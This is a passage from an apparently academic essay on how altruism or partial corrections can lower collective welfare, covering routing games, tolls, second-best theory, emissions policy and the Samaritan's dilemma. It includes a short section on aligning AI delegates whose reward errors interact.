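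They prove this by looking at the reverse change, in which a few altruists become selfish. Traffic then can't rise on the routes the altruists were using and can't fall on the routes the selfish drivers were using, so in effect some traffic moves from the altruists' routes to the selfish drivers' routes. The altruists could already have used those routes but didn't, so the marginal cost there must be at least as high. Moving traffic from a lower marginal cost to a higher one can't reduce the total cost, so the opposite change, making a few selfish drivers altruistic, can't increase it.

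The last part of the argument requires that all drivers have access to the same roads. Suppose the drivers of a few altruistic vans in the three-road example turn selfish. They move from C to B, and the same number of cars move from B to A. The net effect is to move traffic from C, where the marginal cost is 2, to A, where it is 1, so the total cost falls. The bridge kept the vans off A, so their drivers had never rejected it.

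Free combination matters earlier in the proof, where Hill and Brown join pieces of different routes to show that someone would otherwise have had a better option. A trip in two stages shows what goes wrong without it. Each stage offers a narrow road, which takes $x$ hours, and a wide road, which takes 1 hour. A bypass around both stages takes slightly under 3 hours. Two units of traffic make the trip, and nobody may take the wide road twice, which leaves the same three combinations as in Braess's network.

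If all the drivers are selfish, one unit goes narrow-wide and the other wide-narrow. Each trip takes 2 hours, for a total of 4. Now let half the drivers become altruistic. They count a narrow road carrying one unit as 2 hours rather than 1, so either of these routes counts as 3 hours and the bypass looks slightly better. When they switch to it, the selfish drivers start taking both narrow roads, so each narrow road again carries one unit. The selfish drivers still take 2 hours, but the altruists now take 3, and the total rises to 5. If we lift the rule, the altruists take the wide road twice, which takes them 2 hours and delays nobody, and the total returns to 4.

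So equal access alone doesn't prevent a reversal. Nor does free combination alone, since the three parallel roads have no combinations to forbid.

### Tolls that only some drivers heed

A planner can try to make selfish drivers behave like altruists by charging them for the delay they cause. The toll on each road is $x\,\ell'(x)$, the part of the marginal cost that a selfish driver ignores. If everyone values an hour at the same amount of money, this toll produces the best possible routing. If some drivers hardly notice the toll, perhaps because they are rich or their employer pays it, the result is a mixture of altruistic and selfish behaviour.

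*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) introduced the perversity index to measure this risk. In its example, half the drivers respond to the toll and half ignore it. The network is Braess's with a bypass added, and every driver can use every route. The toll raises the total from 4 to 5 for the reason just described.

They then ask whether a better toll would avoid the problem. They consider tolls that a planner sets road by road, knowing how each road's delay depends on its traffic but not how the roads connect. Their main theorem is that when drivers differ enough in how much they care about tolls, any such toll that improves the worst case across all networks must make traffic worse on some network.

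Parallel roads are an exception, as are several sets of parallel roads in a row. On these networks harmless tolls exist, and Brown and Marden show that they are all variants of the marginal-cost toll. The planner must set them no higher than would be right if every driver were as sensitive to tolls as the most sensitive one, so they achieve less when sensitivities vary a lot.

When all drivers respond equally to tolls, but by an amount the planner doesn't know, the tolls that do most to improve the worst case have a perversity index equal to their price of anarchy. On the networks where these tolls perform worst, traffic would have been better with no tolls.

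### When each player is large enough to matter

So far, no driver has been able to affect travel times alone. But many systems have only a few participants, and each one noticeably affects the outcome. In these systems, even a group made up *entirely* of altruists can get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, let each player minimise $1-\alpha$ times its own cost plus $\alpha$ times the total cost, so $\alpha=0$ is selfish and $\alpha=1$ is fully altruistic. For congestion games with linear delays, the price of anarchy is

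$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha},$$

a formula that Caragiannis and colleagues had found earlier. It rises from 5/2 when everyone is selfish to 3 when everyone is fully altruistic.

Chen and colleagues give a three-player game that reaches the limit. In the version with full altruism, each player has a main server and a spare server. Each user of a main server loses 2 points for every player using it, and for a spare the loss is 1 point per player. A player can either stay at home, using its own two servers, or roam, using the other two players' main servers and the next player's spare.

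If all three players stay at home, each incurs 2 + 1 = 3 points, for a total of 9. If all three roam, every main server has two users, so each player incurs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points, for a total of 27. If one roaming player then went home, it would join two users on its main server and one on its spare, and would incur 6 + 2 = 8 points. That is 1 point less for that player but 1 point more for the other two combined. A selfish player would therefore go home, but a fully altruistic one has no reason to, because the total is 27 either way.

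With three selfish players, the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is the good one. With three altruists there is also a bad one, so the total can be 9 or 27. The bad equilibrium exists only when all three players are altruists, because a selfish player would go home and give the others a reason to follow. Replacing one altruist with a selfish player would therefore remove the bad equilibrium, whereas on the roads selfish drivers undermined the altruists' efforts.

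The altruists are stuck because each can change only its own choice. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, describe the equilibria of such games as local optima, where no single player can lower the total but several moving together might. They therefore study groups of players that choose jointly.

Altruism can do even more harm when players share the cost of a facility. Suppose ten households split the bill for a generator that costs 1,000, when one costing 1 would serve them all. A selfish household would switch at once and pay 1 instead of 100. An altruistic household stays because the others would still need the old generator, so switching alone would raise the total cost from 1,000 to 1,001. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in games like this is $n/(1-\alpha)$ for $n$ equally altruistic players,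 which grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Very small players can get stuck too, if welfare has more than one peak. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which everyone chooses between the same two actions. It proves that altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share choosing each action, and only if there are enough altruists. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each, two defectors get 20 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 22 and leaves the cooperator 1. The average payoff is 20 when everyone defects. It falls as the share of cooperators rises, reaching a low of about 16 when 47% cooperate. At that point altruists are indifferent between the two actions, so it counts as an equilibrium. The equilibrium is unstable,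 because if slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate, and if slightly fewer did, every altruist would want to defect.

Mixed populations of larger players have worse guarantees than uniform ones. For linear congestion games in which some players are fully altruistic and others selfish, Chen and colleagues guarantee a price of anarchy of at most 7. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, lowers this to 17/3, or about 5.67, for equilibria in which no player randomises, where these exist. The bound holds whenever nobody cares more about another player than about themselves. Some games reach 17/3 exactly, including games in which players care fully about certain others and not at all about the rest. The limits for uniform populations are much lower, at 2.5 when everyone is selfish and 3 when everyone is altruistic.

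Altruism does improve the guarantee in some games. If every player picks one resource from the same list, as when jobs choose between machines, the price of anarchy with linear delays is $4/(3+\alpha)$, which falls from 4/3 to 1 as the level of altruism $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The guarantee also improves when a fraction $a$ of the players are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. The price of anarchy is then at most $(4-2a)/(3-a)$, which is 1.2 for an even split. These figures assume that players don't choose at random. If they may, there are equilibria with an expected total delay almost twice the minimum at every level of altruism.

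More concern for others isn't always better, even in these games. Bilò reports that the benefit disappears once players weight other people's costs at 0.7 and their own at 0.3, and that with any more weight on others, the guarantee is worse than under selfishness.

### A worse guarantee and a worse outcome

The price of anarchy of a class of games is that of its worst game, which may be different for selfish players and for altruists. A rise from 2.5 to 3 means that altruism makes at least one game worse. The server game is one such game, since it reaches 3 with altruists and no linear congestion game exceeds 2.5 with selfish players. But it doesn't follow that altruism does harm in most games, or in any other particular one. In *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011), for example, one of two network users becomes altruistic and ends up much better off.

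A falling price of anarchy doesn't show that a change is safe, either. Brown and Marden's theorem is about tolls that lower the price of anarchy for a class of networks as a whole while making traffic worse on some of them.

The best equilibrium can also improve while the worst deteriorates. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games the best equilibrium has a total delay at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the optimum. With full altruism this bound is 1, since no player can improve on the lowest possible total. Tolls have the same two effects on larger players. According to *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019), marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium but give a worse price of anarchy than no tolls. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) reports that better-designed taxes lower the price of anarchy to 2.012 for linear delays. Giving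 every player the true total as its objective is therefore not the best design if the aim is to avoid the worst equilibrium.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that whenever a game reaches the worst-case limit for its class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimal outcome. The roaming altruists, for example, see a total of 27 whether they move or not. Hill, Collins and Brown conclude that such games need fine-tuning and are probably rare, and that players could escape the worst case by randomising between choices they consider equally good.

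The exact limit is fragile, but serious harm can survive small changes to the numbers. If the main servers add 1.9 points per user instead of 2, a roaming altruist who went home would raise the total from 25.8 to 25.9. It therefore strictly prefers to stay where it is, and randomising no longer avoids the bad outcome. If everyone stayed at home, the total would be 8.7. Likewise, if road C takes 1.9 hours, the altruistic vans clearly prefer it to B, and the average trip still rises from 1 hour to 1.45.

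## The theory of the second best: errors that cancel each other

In the traffic examples, altruism did harm because selfish drivers changed their routes. Welfare can also fall for a simpler reason, even if nobody reacts. Two faults sometimes offset each other, and repairing only one then leaves the full effect of the other. Economists study such cases in the theory of the *second best*, which is the best outcome available when one of the conditions for the ideal can't be met.

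### A monopolist that pollutes

Suppose buyers take $10-p$ units of a product at price $p$. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 3 of damage to the factory's neighbours. The only firm in the market makes the most profit by charging 6 and selling 4 units.

The monopoly keeps output too low, while the pollution pushes it too high because the firm doesn't pay for the damage. A government could bring in competitors, who would drive the price down to the cost of production, or it could tax each unit by the amount of damage it does. Welfare in the table is the product's value to its buyers, minus the production cost and the damage. The tax is not subtracted because it only transfers money.

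| | Price | Units sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Competition, no tax | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Monopoly, tax of 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Competition, tax of 3 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Either repair alone lowers welfare, but both together raise it. If the monopoly has to stay, the best policy is a subsidy of 2 per unit rather than a pollution tax of 3, because the subsidy gets the monopolist to sell the ideal 5 units. If each unit did less than 2 of damage, however, competition alone would raise welfare.

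### The theorem

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the general result in 1956. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) goes through their short proof.

An economy chooses quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ goods to maximise welfare $F$, subject to a limit on what it can produce, $G=0$. Write $F_i$ for the welfare from a little more of good $i$, and $G_i$ for the productive capacity it uses up. At the best point $F_i=\lambda G_i$ for every good, where $\lambda$ is the value of a little more capacity. Dividing by the same equation for good $n$ gives the conditions for the ideal:

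$$\frac{F_i}{F_n}=\frac{G_i}{G_n}.$$

The rate at which people would swap one good for another equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other.

Now suppose something permanently breaks this condition for good 1, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k\neq 1$. A monopolist that always charges $k$ times its cost would have this effect. Maximising welfare again with this extra constraint adds a term to each equation, which becomes $F_i=\beta G_i+\mu H_i$. Here $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers on the two constraints, and $H_i$ is the rate at which a little more of good $i$ changes the gap $F_1/F_n-k\,G_1/G_n$. Dividing as before gives

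$$\frac{F_i}{F_n}=\frac{G_i}{G_n}\cdot\frac{1+\mu H_i/(\beta G_i)}{1+\mu H_n/(\beta G_n)}.$$

Unless the last fraction equals 1, the old condition for good $i$ is now the wrong one to aim for, even if the economy can still meet it. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

A constant $k$ isn't realistic. In the table above, the ratio of the monopolist's price to its cost falls from 3 before the tax to 1.5 afterwards, when the tax is included in the cost. Athanasiou made this objection in 1966, and Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts it. He says the rule was only an illustration, meant to represent the many distortions that governments can't remove.

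The theorem is only that the second-best state *need not* meet the remaining conditions, but people also tend to overstate it. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* collects cases of philosophers who take it to mean that the second-best state *must* break those conditions, or even that it can't resemble the ideal at all.

### Two agents who don't react

Buyers and sellers react to prices, so the monopoly example still contains some responses. A model with two agents can do without them. Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of the two agents' behaviour from the ideal, with the sign giving the direction, and let welfare be

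$$W=-x^2-y^2-2cxy.$$

The number $c$ is between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly the two errors interact. The best outcome is $x=y=0$, where welfare is 0. If $c$ is positive, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Take $c=0.5$ and suppose agent 2 is stuck at $y=10$. Welfare is then $-x^2-10x-100$, which is highest at $x=-5$, where it equals −75. Correcting agent 1 to $x=0$ lowers it to −100. Any $x$ between −10 and 0 gives higher welfare than $x=0$. Below −10, agent 1's error is so large that correcting it raises welfare, for example from −124 to −100 when agent 1 starts at $x=-12$.

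Let person 1's payoff be $-x^2$ and person 2's be $-y^2-xy$, which sum to $W$. Agent 2 has a faulty objective that is highest at $y=10$ whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 also has a fault, which puts it at $x=-5$. When its developer aligns it with its user, person 1, it moves to $x=0$. Person 1 gains 25 and person 2 loses 50, so total welfare falls by 25, which makes this a welfare reversal.

If the developer had given agent 1 the objective $W$ instead, it would have stayed at −5, because true welfare is a safe objective when no other agent responds. Cancelling errors are therefore a danger when developers align agents with their users, train them to act as they would in an ideal world, or give them a welfare function that is only nearly right. For example, a developer who measured the harm from each agent separately might arrive at $-x^2-y^2$, which leaves out the interaction, and an agent with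 that objective would also move to 0.

On Wiens's reading, this isn't strictly a case of the 1956 theorem, because holding $y$ at 10 fixes a *level*, whereas Lipsey and Lancaster fixed a *relation* between quantities, such as a markup over cost. When only the level of $y$ is fixed, agent 1 can still follow the ordinary marginal rule, changing $x$ as long as that raises welfare, although the best $x$ is no longer 0. The marginal rule itself can fail under a fixed relation, because changing one quantity also changes the faulty one. Something similar happens when other agents respond strategically.

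### When correcting one error is safe

Economists have looked for reforms that are safe despite the theorem. The table applies several of them to the same starting point, $(x,y)=(-5,10)$ with $c=0.5$.

| Change | New errors | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−5, 10) | −75 |
| Remove the smaller error | (0, 10) | −100 |
| Remove the larger error | (−5, 0) | −25 |
| Cut the larger error to the size of the smaller | (−5, 5) | −25 |
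| Halve both errors | (−2.5, 5) | −18.75 |
| Remove both errors | (0, 0) | 0 |

**If the errors don't interact** ($c=0$), removing either one always helps. In 1965 Davis and Whinston pointed out that the theorem likewise doesn't apply to an economy whose parts are separable. If more of good $i$ doesn't change the marginal values or costs of goods 1 and $n$, then $H_i$ is zero, and the ideal condition still holds between any two such goods. Lipsey agrees, and says that he and Lancaster had meant to exclude such cases, but he knows of "few, if any" demonstrated examples in real economies.

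Weak interaction limits the harm but doesn't rule it out. With $c=0.1$ and agent 2 stuck at 10, the best $x$ is −1, and moving to 0 lowers welfare only from −99 to −100. In general, removing agent 1's error lowers welfare by at most $c^2y^2$, so the harm shrinks quickly as the interaction weakens.

In the two-agent model, shrinking both errors in the same proportion always raises welfare. Multiplying them by some fraction multiplies the welfare shortfall by the square of that fraction, whatever $c$ is.

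Cutting taxes in proportion doesn't move an economy in a straight line, so economists had to prove that it raises welfare. According to *Comment on The Welfare Loss from Price Distortion*, Foster and Sonnenschein showed this fairly generally for proportional cuts in price distortions in an economy with one consumer. That is a big simplification, because with one consumer no reform can help some people at the expense of others. *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare* (Foster and Sonnenschein, 1970) also found that a set of taxes and subsidies determines what the consumer ends up with only under stringent conditions.

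The rule is also hard to apply. Lipsey asks how anyone would measure an equal reduction across different kinds of distortion. A government can halve every tariff, but halving a monopoly or a lack of information is hard to define. Agents with different kinds of fault raise the same problem. And the rule requires everyone to improve at once, so it can't show that improving one agent alone is safe.

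**Largest error first.** From (−5, 10), removing agent 2's error first takes welfare from −75 to −25 and then to 0. The opposite order goes by way of −100. The best-known result of this type is about import tariffs, and it is more cautious than "largest first" suggests. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proves that a small country gains by lowering its highest tariff *to the level of the second highest*, not by abolishing it. Kreickemeier and Raimondos-Møller (2006) call this the *concertina rule*. Hatta assumes that tariffs are the economy's only distortions, and adds three conditions:

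- There are no inferior goods, which are goods that people buy less of as they get richer.
- The good with the highest tariff is a substitute for every other good, in both consumption and production.
- The goods that the country doesn't trade are also substitutes for all the others.

If the cut goes below the second-highest level, it can lower welfare. Suppose the interaction is strong, with $c=0.9$, and the errors are −9 and 10. They cancel almost completely, and welfare is −19. Cutting the larger error to 9 raises welfare to −16.2, but removing it lowers welfare to −81. With two agents, cutting the larger error to the size of the smaller always helps, while removing it is guaranteed to help only if $|c| \le 0.5$.

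With three agents, even trimming can lower welfare, because the model has no equivalent of Hatta's conditions. If every pair interacts in the same way, with $c=0.6$ and errors of 10, −9 and −9, welfare is −143.2. Trimming the 10 to 9 lowers it to −145.8, because the largest error was offsetting both of the others.

Lipsey gives a counterexample from trade. A country makes good X and imports Y and Z, with a fixed tariff on Z. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, so lowering it to Z's level goes too far. If they use Y together with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y. He adds that such rules nearly always cover one type of distortion in isolation, and nobody knows whether they would hold with other types present.

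### What to do when nobody knows how the errors interact

All these conditions require some knowledge of how the errors interact. Soon after 1956, some economists concluded that judging any reform required a model of the whole economy. Davis and Whinston thought this requirement unhelpful and probably not feasible, and looked for ways to treat part of an economy separately. Others have dismissed the theory as a guide to policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* says it may be useful only for blackboard demonstrations.

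The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a more constructive answer in 1977 with his theory of *third best*. If you know that other things are wrong but not which way they push, he argued, you should follow the ordinary ideal rule. For example, suppose that in the two-agent model agent 2's error is either 10 or −10, with equal probability, and $c=0.5$ again. Following the ideal rule, $x=0$, gives −100 either way. Setting $x=-5$ to offset an error of 10 gives −75 if the guess is right and −175 if it is wrong, for an average of −125. A wrong guess lowers welfare by 75 while a right one raises it by only 25, because welfare falls more and more steeply away from its peak.

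Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replies that this reasoning favours the status quo. Ng imagines that $x$ starts at its ideal value, but a real reformer finds it somewhere else and doesn't know whether the best value is higher or lower. By Ng's own logic, any small move then has a negative expected value. Lipsey (2017) states the general rule that a reformer who doesn't have enough information to determine what to do should do nothing.

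In the two-agent model, both pieces of advice follow from the same formula. Expected welfare is highest when $x$ equals the average of the values that might be best, which is $-c$ times the expected value of $y$. Ng assumes that this average is zero, and Lipsey assumes that it is the current value of $x$. Which assumption is right depends on how $x$ reached its current value, not on the shape of the welfare function. If agent 1 is at −5 purely by accident, its position contains no information about agent 2, and Ng's advice is better. If someone adjusted agent 1 by trial and error while agent 2 was already misbehaving, then −5 is evidence of what works, and Lipsey's case for leaving it alone is stronger.

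Lipsey also disputes the assumption that welfare falls ever more steeply. It can't hold everywhere, since no tax on peanuts alone could reduce a country's welfare to zero. But in his worked example, with a 10% tax fixed on one good, the welfare curve stops steepening only when the tax on another good reaches about 94%. He leaves open whether this happens at lower rates in other cases, so the objection is not yet a strong one against small changes.

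The same example shows how often the ordinary rule can go wrong. With the 10% tax in place, abolishing the tax on the other good lowers welfare if that tax was 9.6% or less. If the fixed tax is 100%, this limit rises to 61%. But calculating these limits requires knowing how the goods interact, and Ng's advice is for people who lack that knowledge.

In *Theory of Third Best*, Ng says he never tried to refute the second-best result. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that the theories of second best and third best are both formally correct. They still disagree about when to apply third best, and Lipsey would apply it only where the ordinary rule is already in force.

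Lipsey doesn't oppose partial reform either. He thinks that no general rule can guarantee an increase in the whole community's welfare, but that economists can still give good advice on narrower questions, such as how to cut a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost. One of his examples is Ontario Hydro, an electricity company that for years charged the average cost of its power. Its hydroelectric plants produced the cheapest power, and power from every new plant cost more than the average. The company kept building plants to meet demand at the average price, although customers weren't willing to pay the full cost of the new power. Economists can see this problem without a model of the Canadian economy. Lipsey sees second-best theory mainly as a warning to watch for side effects in apparently unrelated places.

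### Ideals, pills and biases

The mathematics also holds outside economics, as Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote. Wiens applies it to political ideals. He imagines rating societies by freedom $f$, equality $e$ and security $s$, each from 0 to 1. A society's value is $e\times f\times s$, and the three trade off so that $f+e^2s^2=1$. The ideal society has $f\approx0.67$ and $e=s\approx0.76$.

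If circumstances cap equality at 0.6, the best society keeps freedom at 0.67 and raises security to about 0.96, which preserves the ideal balance between freedom and security. Wiens regards this as the adjustment one would expect. He contrasts it with a constraint that fixes the *balance* between freedom and security at $f/s=4se^2$ instead of the ideal $2se^2$. The best society then also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality, $f/e=2es^2$.

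That contrast shows less than it seems to, because the two ideal balances both multiply out to $f=2e^2s^2$. They are the same condition, so breaking one also breaks the other. The example therefore doesn't show a condition that people could still meet but shouldn't, though the general proof doesn't depend on this example.

Hammerton and Patra use a medical case adapted from the philosopher David Estlund. A doctor prescribes one pill for a critical heart condition and another for the first pill's debilitating side effects. If one pill is unavailable, taking the other alone may be a bad idea. A rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes don't have this problem, because each works independently.

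Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, defends the idea of getting as close to the ideal as possible. If we describe outcomes by things that are good in themselves, each adds its value independently of the others, and more of each is always better, then the best attainable outcome is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. Errors in *behaviour* can still cancel each other, because behaviour is good or bad largely because of its effects. The ideal can also remain the right goal when some of the steps towards it do harm, as (0, 0) does in the two-agent model. *Assessing Ideal Theories* likewise finds that the theory of second best doesn't undermine ideals as targets for reform.

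Errors of judgement can cancel too. Suppose a job will take 10 days. The person planning it is too optimistic and guesses 7, but is also overcautious and adds 40% to every guess, which gives 9.8. Correcting only the caution would lower the estimate to 7, while correcting only the optimism would raise it to 14. A person with advisers biased in opposite directions faces much the same problem.

In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) argues that the formal model applies to some questions about what to believe. Second-best problems can arise when people are supposed to update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and when a group divides up the work of inquiry. In *Effective Altruism Despite the Second-best Challenge*, Ng (2020) raises the same difficulty for charity, since donors can't correct every problem in the world and their gifts indirectly affect the problems they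 leave uncorrected.

### Incomplete contracts and AI delegates

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply a related idea from economics by comparing an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every situation. Economists have long accepted that nobody can write one, because the drafters can't foresee everything, some things can't be verified, and covering every case would cost too much. They argue that faulty reward functions are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that developers should look for the best design given that some faults will remain.

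That is a second-best problem in the broad sense, but with one principal and one agent. The problem for several agents also starts from the premise that every reward function has gaps. If so, any agent that a developer improves will work alongside others whose reward functions still have gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe the *first welfare theorem* as a kind of alignment result. The theorem states that if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends it to economies where AI *delegates* choose on people's behalf. The paper defines each delegate's divergence as the delegate's objective minus its principal's welfare. Its version of the theorem requires the economy to account for the cost of every such divergence, along with other effects of AI systems,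 such as manipulation.

The second-best point is not the main claim of either work, but a reader of Perrier's theorem would need it. The theorem gives conditions for an efficient outcome and doesn't rank economies that meet only some of them. Lipsey and Lancaster's result is a reason not to assume that meeting more of the conditions is always better.

Perrier's treatment of delegation chains contains a case of cancelling errors, though he introduces it for another purpose. When one delegate passes work to another, the last delegate's divergence from the person's welfare is the sum of the divergences added at each link. Suppose a traveller values an hour saved at 20 dollars. Her assistant mistakenly uses 25 and hands the booking to a second agent, which always subtracts 5 from the figure it receives. The second agent therefore uses 20 and books the trip she would want. If the developer corrects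 the assistant to 20, the second agent uses 15 and starts booking trips that are too slow. The correction would have been harmless if the second agent had always used 20, regardless of the figure it received.

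## When other agents respond to a kinder one

The second booking agent followed a fixed rule, subtracting 5 from whatever figure it received. But an agent with its own objective will often change its behaviour when another agent becomes kinder. It may be kinder in return, do less of its own share or exploit the kinder agent, and the effect of its reaction can outweigh the effect of the kindness.

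### Adding up the direct effect and the response

Suppose agent 1 does an amount $a$ of something helpful, and agent 2 responds with an amount $b=r(a)$ of something else. If agent 1 does slightly more, welfare changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{da}=\frac{\partial W}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial W}{\partial b}\,r'(a).$$

The term $\partial W/\partial a$ is the direct effect, which is the change in welfare per unit of $a$ if agent 2 does not respond. The rest is the effect of agent 2's response, which is the change in $b$ per unit of $a$ times the change in welfare per unit of $b$.

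Suppose two countries share a pollution problem. Each pays for its own emissions cuts, but every cut benefits both. At current levels, one more unit of cuts by either country is worth 2 to country 1 and 1 to country 2. Both are selfish, so each has cut emissions until the next unit would cost it exactly what it would gain.

If country 1 now cuts slightly more, it breaks even and country 2 gains, so the direct effect is 1 per unit. But country 2 has less reason to cut when its neighbour does more. Say it cuts 0.6 units less for every extra unit from country 1. Country 2 breaks even on that change, while country 1 loses 2 for each unit that country 2 no longer cuts. The total effect is

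$$1+2\times(-0.6)=-0.2.$$

Pollution still falls, by 0.4 units for each extra unit that country 1 cuts. Welfare also falls, because some of the cutting has moved from a country where a cut costs 1 to one where it costs 2.

If country 1 now maximises the welfare of both countries, taking country 2's cuts as given, it adds cuts until the direct effect is zero. In the table, the direct effect shrinks steadily as cutting gets more expensive, and reaches zero after one extra unit.

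| Extra cuts by country 1 | Direct effect | Effect of the response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Over the whole unit, welfare falls by 0.7. The result in the last row holds more generally. When an agent is already close to the welfare-maximising choice, moving the rest of the way has almost no direct effect on welfare, so whether it helps depends only on how the other agents respond.

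So some altruism can help while more does harm. If cuts were worth only 1 to country 1, the effect of the response would be −0.6. The first 0.4 units of extra cuts would then raise welfare by 0.08, but the remaining 0.6 units would lower it by 0.18.

### Which responses are safe

Two actions are *strategic substitutes* if one agent doing more makes the other do less, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other do more. Either kind can make the collective outcome worse, depending on whether the other agent's action is good or bad for welfare.

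| | Agent 2's action raises welfare | Agent 2's action lowers welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Harmful response: a neighbour cuts its emissions by less | Helpful response: more careful checking leads to less cheating |
| **Complements** | Helpful response: one favour leads to another | Harmful response: a free supply leads to heavy use |

If agent 2 responds by doing more good or less harm, any change with a positive direct effect raises welfare. For a large change, both conditions must hold at every point between the old behaviour and the new.

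When the response is harmful, the change can be worth making only if its direct effect is larger than that harm. The supply game is in the bottom right cell because of agent 2's objective and options, so nobody could have found the problem by examining agent 1 alone.

### Cutting emissions alone

The pollution example is a version of a model by the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interests require. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out the model and the usual assumptions: each further cut brings a smaller benefit than the one before and costs more. Country 2's response is then

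$$r'(a)=\frac{B''}{C''-B''},$$

where $B''$ is the rate at which its marginal benefit changes as total cuts grow (a negative number) and $C''$ is the rate at which its marginal cost changes as its own cuts grow (a positive one). This is always between −1 and 0. Country 2 therefore cancels part of country 1's extra cut but never all of it, and total emissions fall.

By Brandt's account, Hoel also found that at worst a unilateral cut can *increase* total emissions. If each country sets its own cuts, this requires $r'(a)$ to be below −1, which by the formula happens only if $C''$ is negative, meaning each further cut is cheaper than the last. Large pieces of equipment can have this effect. Suppose country 2 can either install a filter that cuts 5 units, at a cost of 30, or do nothing, and that total cuts of $q$ are worth $10q-q^2/2$ to it. If country 1 does nothing, the filter is worth 37.5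 to country 2, which buys it. If country 1 cuts 2 units, the filter is worth only 27.5, so country 2 doesn't buy it, and total cuts drop from 5 units to 2.

Welfare can fall under much milder conditions than that. Starting from selfish behaviour, a small extra cut by country 1 lowers welfare whenever the size of country 2's response is greater than country 2's marginal benefit divided by country 1's. In the example above, the response is 0.6 and the ratio is 1/2, so welfare falls. If both countries benefit equally, the first small cut never lowers welfare, because the response is smaller than 1. The risk is greatest when the country that acts alone is the one that suffers most from the pollution, which seems likely to happen often.

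Hoel concluded that it might not be "particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government into cutting emissions alone. Brandt replied that a cut can also give other countries information. If a country has privately learned that cutting is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere, it can credibly show this to the others by making a large cut, and they may respond by cutting more. If costs were unrelated, the others would learn only that the first country can cut cheaply, so they would expect more from it and do less themselves.

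Brandt also warns that the country that goes first is the one that expects the best response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

### The Samaritan and the rotten kid

Economists have two well-known results about how selfish people respond to an altruist, and they appear to contradict each other. James Buchanan described the *Samaritan's dilemma* in 1975: someone who can count on help has less reason to help himself. But according to Gary Becker's *rotten kid theorem* of 1974, even a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if a parent who cares about everyone controls the money. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) shows that the difference lies partly in who acts first.

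In a numerical example of the Samaritan's dilemma, a recipient can earn an amount $x$, but the effort lowers his payoff by $x^2/12$. The Samaritan can give him $y$. The recipient's total income $m=x+y$ adds $2m-m^2/20$ to his payoff, so each extra dollar is worth less to him than the one before. An altruistic Samaritan maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

| Samaritan | Recipient earns | Gift | Samaritan's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Total |
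|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Altruistic, gives first | 6 | 4 | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Altruistic, gives last | 0 | 10 | −10 | 15 | 5 |

An extra dollar is worth 1 to the recipient when his income is 10, so an altruistic Samaritan who gives last tops up his income to 10 whatever he has earned. The recipient expects this and doesn't work. Their total payoff is 5, less than the 7.5 they would have had if the Samaritan were selfish. Both could do better. If the recipient earned 6 and received 8, his payoff would be 15.2 instead of 15, and the Samaritan would give 2 less.

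An altruist who fixes the gift first avoids this, because the recipient can no longer influence it. In this example, the altruist and recipient also reach the good outcome if they decide at the same time.

Giving last isn't always worse than selfishness, either. With these payoffs, the altruist lowers the total only if the recipient would have earned more than 5 alone. If effort were six times as costly, the recipient would earn about 1.8 without help, which would also be the total, so even a badly timed gift would raise the total to 5.

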